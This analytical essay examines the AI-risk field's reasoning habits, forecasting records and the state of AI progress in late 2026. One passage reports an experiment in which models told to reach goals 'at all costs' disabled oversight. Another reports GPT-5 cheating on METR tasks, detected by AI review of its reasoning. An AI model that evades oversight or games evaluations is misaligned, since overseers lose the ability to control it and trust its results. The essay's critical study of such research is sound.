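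The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her 132 signs. She signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but when he recorded their sessions and counted what Nim did, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

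Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure on excitement about an astonishing idea, too few safeguards against the researchers' own wishful thinking, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled the oversight that stood in their way. A mundane explanation is that they were following the instruction. An experimenter could test this by running the same scenario without those words and counting how often the behaviour still occurred.

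Summerfield and his colleagues add that most of the papers on scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who had already argued that very powerful AI might be near. People with that view may over-interpret worrying behaviour without being dishonest. Summerfield's group was criticizing studies published by mid-2025, and they say that scheming is possible in principle and worth studying properly. A language model is also much easier to investigate than a chimpanzee, since a sceptic with access to the same model can repeat a conversation a thousand times with one sentence changed.

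The story isn't evidence for either of the cultures that shaped the field over the other. The Gardners published their work on Washoe in *Science*, so peer review hadn't prevented the mistake. An enthusiast uncovered it, having kept better records than his colleagues, and reported a result he hadn't wanted.

### Which habits came from where

A habit is weak evidence of influence from LessWrong or Oxford philosophy if people who had no contact with either also share it. Machine-learning researchers in general post papers online before review, so this is not a distinctively LessWrong habit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in most other fields. Researchers facing that delay would probably publish early regardless of what they had read. Posting on LessWrong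 itself is more distinctive, as is answering a technical question with a long essay in the community's own vocabulary, a habit Muehlhauser was already complaining about in 2011.

The Oxford side shared LessWrong's confidence in self-taught outsiders. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees said that people from hedge funds had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school, so "everybody is self-taught". The philosophers at Giving What We Can were judging tropical medicine, which was as far from their training as quantum mechanics was from the bloggers'. In 2012 the organization had to revise its estimate of how much good deworming pills do, after others found serious errors in the figures it had relied on.

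Oxford's clearest contribution was a moral theory and a way of arguing for it. MacAskill, Ord and their colleagues had worked for years on the question in population ethics that the computer science student changed his mind about. Another interviewee, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained that fighting malaria looked less effective by comparison once people counted the enormous number of possible future lives. LessWrong writers had made similar points, but donors could read the philosophers' version in books by established academics.

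The fear that Cremer and Kemp reported can be explained without reference to either culture, because people in any field with one dominant donor will hesitate to offend it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that the foundation is its main funder. The field's small size also encourages people to hire those they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Ford that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet.

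Commercial pressure came later still. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for unflattering implications, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former employee, a researcher, said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

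## Forecasts checked against what AI has done

The argument that AI might destroy humanity contains predictions about how fast AI will improve, how it will misbehave, and whether people will fail to stop it. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the others. People can now check many old forecasts about speed but hardly any about misbehaviour, and most forecasts of extinction have deadlines of 2070 or later.

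### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 participants for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the institute also offered bonuses to persuasive writers who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

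The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined. The estimates for AI alone come from the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

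The two groups' odds of extinction from AI differ by a factor of about eight. If both had followed the equal-weight view of disagreement and taken the geometric mean of their odds, both would have arrived at a probability of about 1.1%. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months "neither side materially moved the other's views".

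Karger and his colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

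Some participants had a simpler explanation, that the discussions weren't very good. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. The dozen teammates mostly had anonymous usernames. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Four months of slow comment threads with a shrinking team is a weak test of whether good arguments can change people's minds.

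The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore partly compared the merged community with outsiders, and its results can't separate LessWrong's influence from Oxford's.

The form of the question may also have affected the answers. In a related survey of the public, people who gave odds such as "1 in 1,000" estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages did. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but a reader pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates enormously.

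### Scoring the near-term questions

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to the results:

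| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. The experts gave each one a higher probability than the other group did, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in their favour. But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Counting them as one surprise gives a ratio closer to 3 to 1.

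Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the questions about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only about AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

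Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports Hanson's outside view. But the institute adds that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would have been useless for forecasting AI progress.

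### One bet, one bit

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had estimated AI's chances at the olympiad earlier, in an online discussion in November 2021. Christiano, who worked on AI safety, expected AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky did. The two wanted a question that would show who was right, but they had surprising difficulty finding one. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. But a bet on that could hardly be settled in Yudkowsky's favor until shortly before the world ended.

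They settled on whether an AI would win olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, about double the figure on a public forecasting site, and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano worked out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* how much credit each of them should get, before anyone knew the answer. His figures match a standard method called the logarithmic score:

score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

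A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts get lower negative scores.

| | If AI wins gold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (16%) | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Christiano (8%) | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Winner's margin | 1 bit | about 1/8 bit |

One bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to understand AI should therefore have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky after the gold medals, or to only 52% for Christiano if no AI had won. Yudkowsky would need about seven independent wins of this size to move the odds from even to more than 100 to 1 in his favour.

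Even one bit of evidence may be too much credit for Yudkowsky. Neither man had spent long on the question, and one commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only 5% instead of doubling it. Christiano largely agreed and moved his own suggestion about weights to a footnote. He wrote that he had never worked in the field and that the bet mostly tested one of his intuitions about it. Yudkowsky also thought the event probably wouldn't happen, even though he got credit for predicting it.

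Another commenter gave a probability of 30%. When asked why, he said he just had an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. He beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but people don't cite him as an authority on AI.

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. This made it harder for him to explain the result away. Few journal articles include such specific commitments about how a result would change the author's views. When the market that tracked the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation, one reader admitted to having lost track of what the underlying disagreement was.

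### Misses, and the hits people remember

Yudkowsky's earlier record was much worse. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010 at the latest, and he thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. Garfinkel cited this in 2022 as a reason to defer to Yudkowsky less. The forecast belongs in the record because someone who always expects a technology soon will eventually be right if it arrives at all. Still, it is fair to give it less weight because he was young, and particularly because he had publicly criticized his earlier reasoning by 2008.

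Academics tended to err in the other direction. Most voters in the 2006 conference poll thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away or impossible, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents later gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2040. It is too early to score either survey, but both groups now seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

Comparing Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast with the 2006 poll would make the rationalists look better, while comparing his nanotechnology forecast with a cautious professor's would make the academics look better. Memorable forecasts are a biased sample. Suppose 500 people each guess at random the year of a breakthrough that will happen within the next 20 years. About 25 will be right, and the public will hear far more from them than from the other 475.

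One reader of the tournament results noticed that several forecasters with outstanding records in Scott Alexander's prediction contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that people notice examples they agree with. The tournament avoided much of this problem by recording everyone's answers to the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. Nobody recorded the forecasts of bloggers and Oxford philosophers this way in 2008.

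### Where AI stands in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, it doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated version in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

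AI is weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

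Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

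The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of its members estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

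The biggest change in the forecasts came on 10 November. All the contributors to that month's update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only an even chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029.

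Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a factor that large by November at below 4%.

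When a measurement is this surprising, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Lifland and his colleagues mostly blamed the model. Outsiders, whether journal referees or blog commenters, can do little to help them decide, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) considered METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion after that. For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, better AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to increase the total research effort, and the effort has to produce still better AI. Davidson thought the first step looked much stronger than he had previously believed. The second could still fail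 if researchers run short of computers for their experiments, though a doubling of speed had already refuted the most pessimistic economists on this point.

This evidence doesn't clearly favor either side of the 2008 debate. AI has improved over years at several competing companies, as Hanson expected, rather than surpassing everyone within days. But AI now seems to be speeding up its own development, which was the core of Yudkowsky's argument, and most academics didn't expect that this soon.

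### How AI misbehaves

Early writers rarely attached dates or probabilities to their predictions about misbehaviour, so nobody can score those predictions numerically. In a 2012 story about a machine that satisfies a patient's request by driving him to suicide, Yudkowsky warned that AI would follow the letter of an instruction and defeat its purpose. Milder cases have occurred many times. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

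The cheating is evidence against the view that such problems would never arise. It is less useful for deciding between Yudkowsky and his more careful critics. Garfinkel had said in 2020 that he would expect failed or harmless attempts at deception before any dangerous ones, and this cheating was harmless enough for evaluators to catch and report. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't deliberately hiding its abilities. Hiding them would have been better evidence of a long-term plan than the cheating was.

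In 2015, Ernest Davis suggested that an AI should avoid whatever a group of admirable historical figures would have condemned. His suggestion has held up better than its critics might have expected, because today's chatbots can make a reasonable guess at what such people would have thought, without anyone having programmed that ability by hand. Davis was therefore right that a machine could understand the instruction, but the cheating shows that a machine may understand what people want and still do something else.

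### From speed to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so having correctly predicted rapid progress may not be a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. A correlation could still appear in 2030, when the next group of questions comes due, because only 38 questions had resolved and many of those had nothing to do with AI.

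The arithmetic of Carlsmith's argument explains why speed settles so little. The superforecasters who reviewed his report gave an 80% chance that the necessary technology would be possible and affordable by 2070, and a 1% chance of catastrophe. If they became certain about the technology and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise to

1% / 0.8 = 1.25%

Even if they were completely wrong about the olympiad, they could still have good reasons to expect people to keep control. Faster progress might also change their other answers, since it leaves less time to make AI safe. Lifland and his colleagues make this argument. They want an industry-wide pause because they think companies aren't on track to control the systems that Lifland's group expects in 2027. But good forecasts of test scores don't establish that, because it also depends on companies and safety methods.

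The absence of a catastrophe so far proves equally little. Most people who fear one expect it only after AI surpasses humans, so they and their critics both expected none by December 2026, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Survival is stronger evidence against predictions of early disaster. If someone in 1999 had put the chance of extinction by 2010 at 80%, survival would have been about five times as probable on the view of a sceptic who put that chance near zero.

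Extinction also distorts the record of forecasts, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of it. Suppose humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9^10). The survivors might easily conclude that people who warn of extinction are always wrong, even if every warning had correctly put the risk at 10%.

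Better tests may come soon. One tournament question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it would again be evidence only about the speed of AI progress. Evidence about catastrophe would have to come from the years after machines overtake people. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of disaster within ten years of that point, and another gives 5%. If humanity is still in control after those ten years, the result will favour the second person by 19 to 1.
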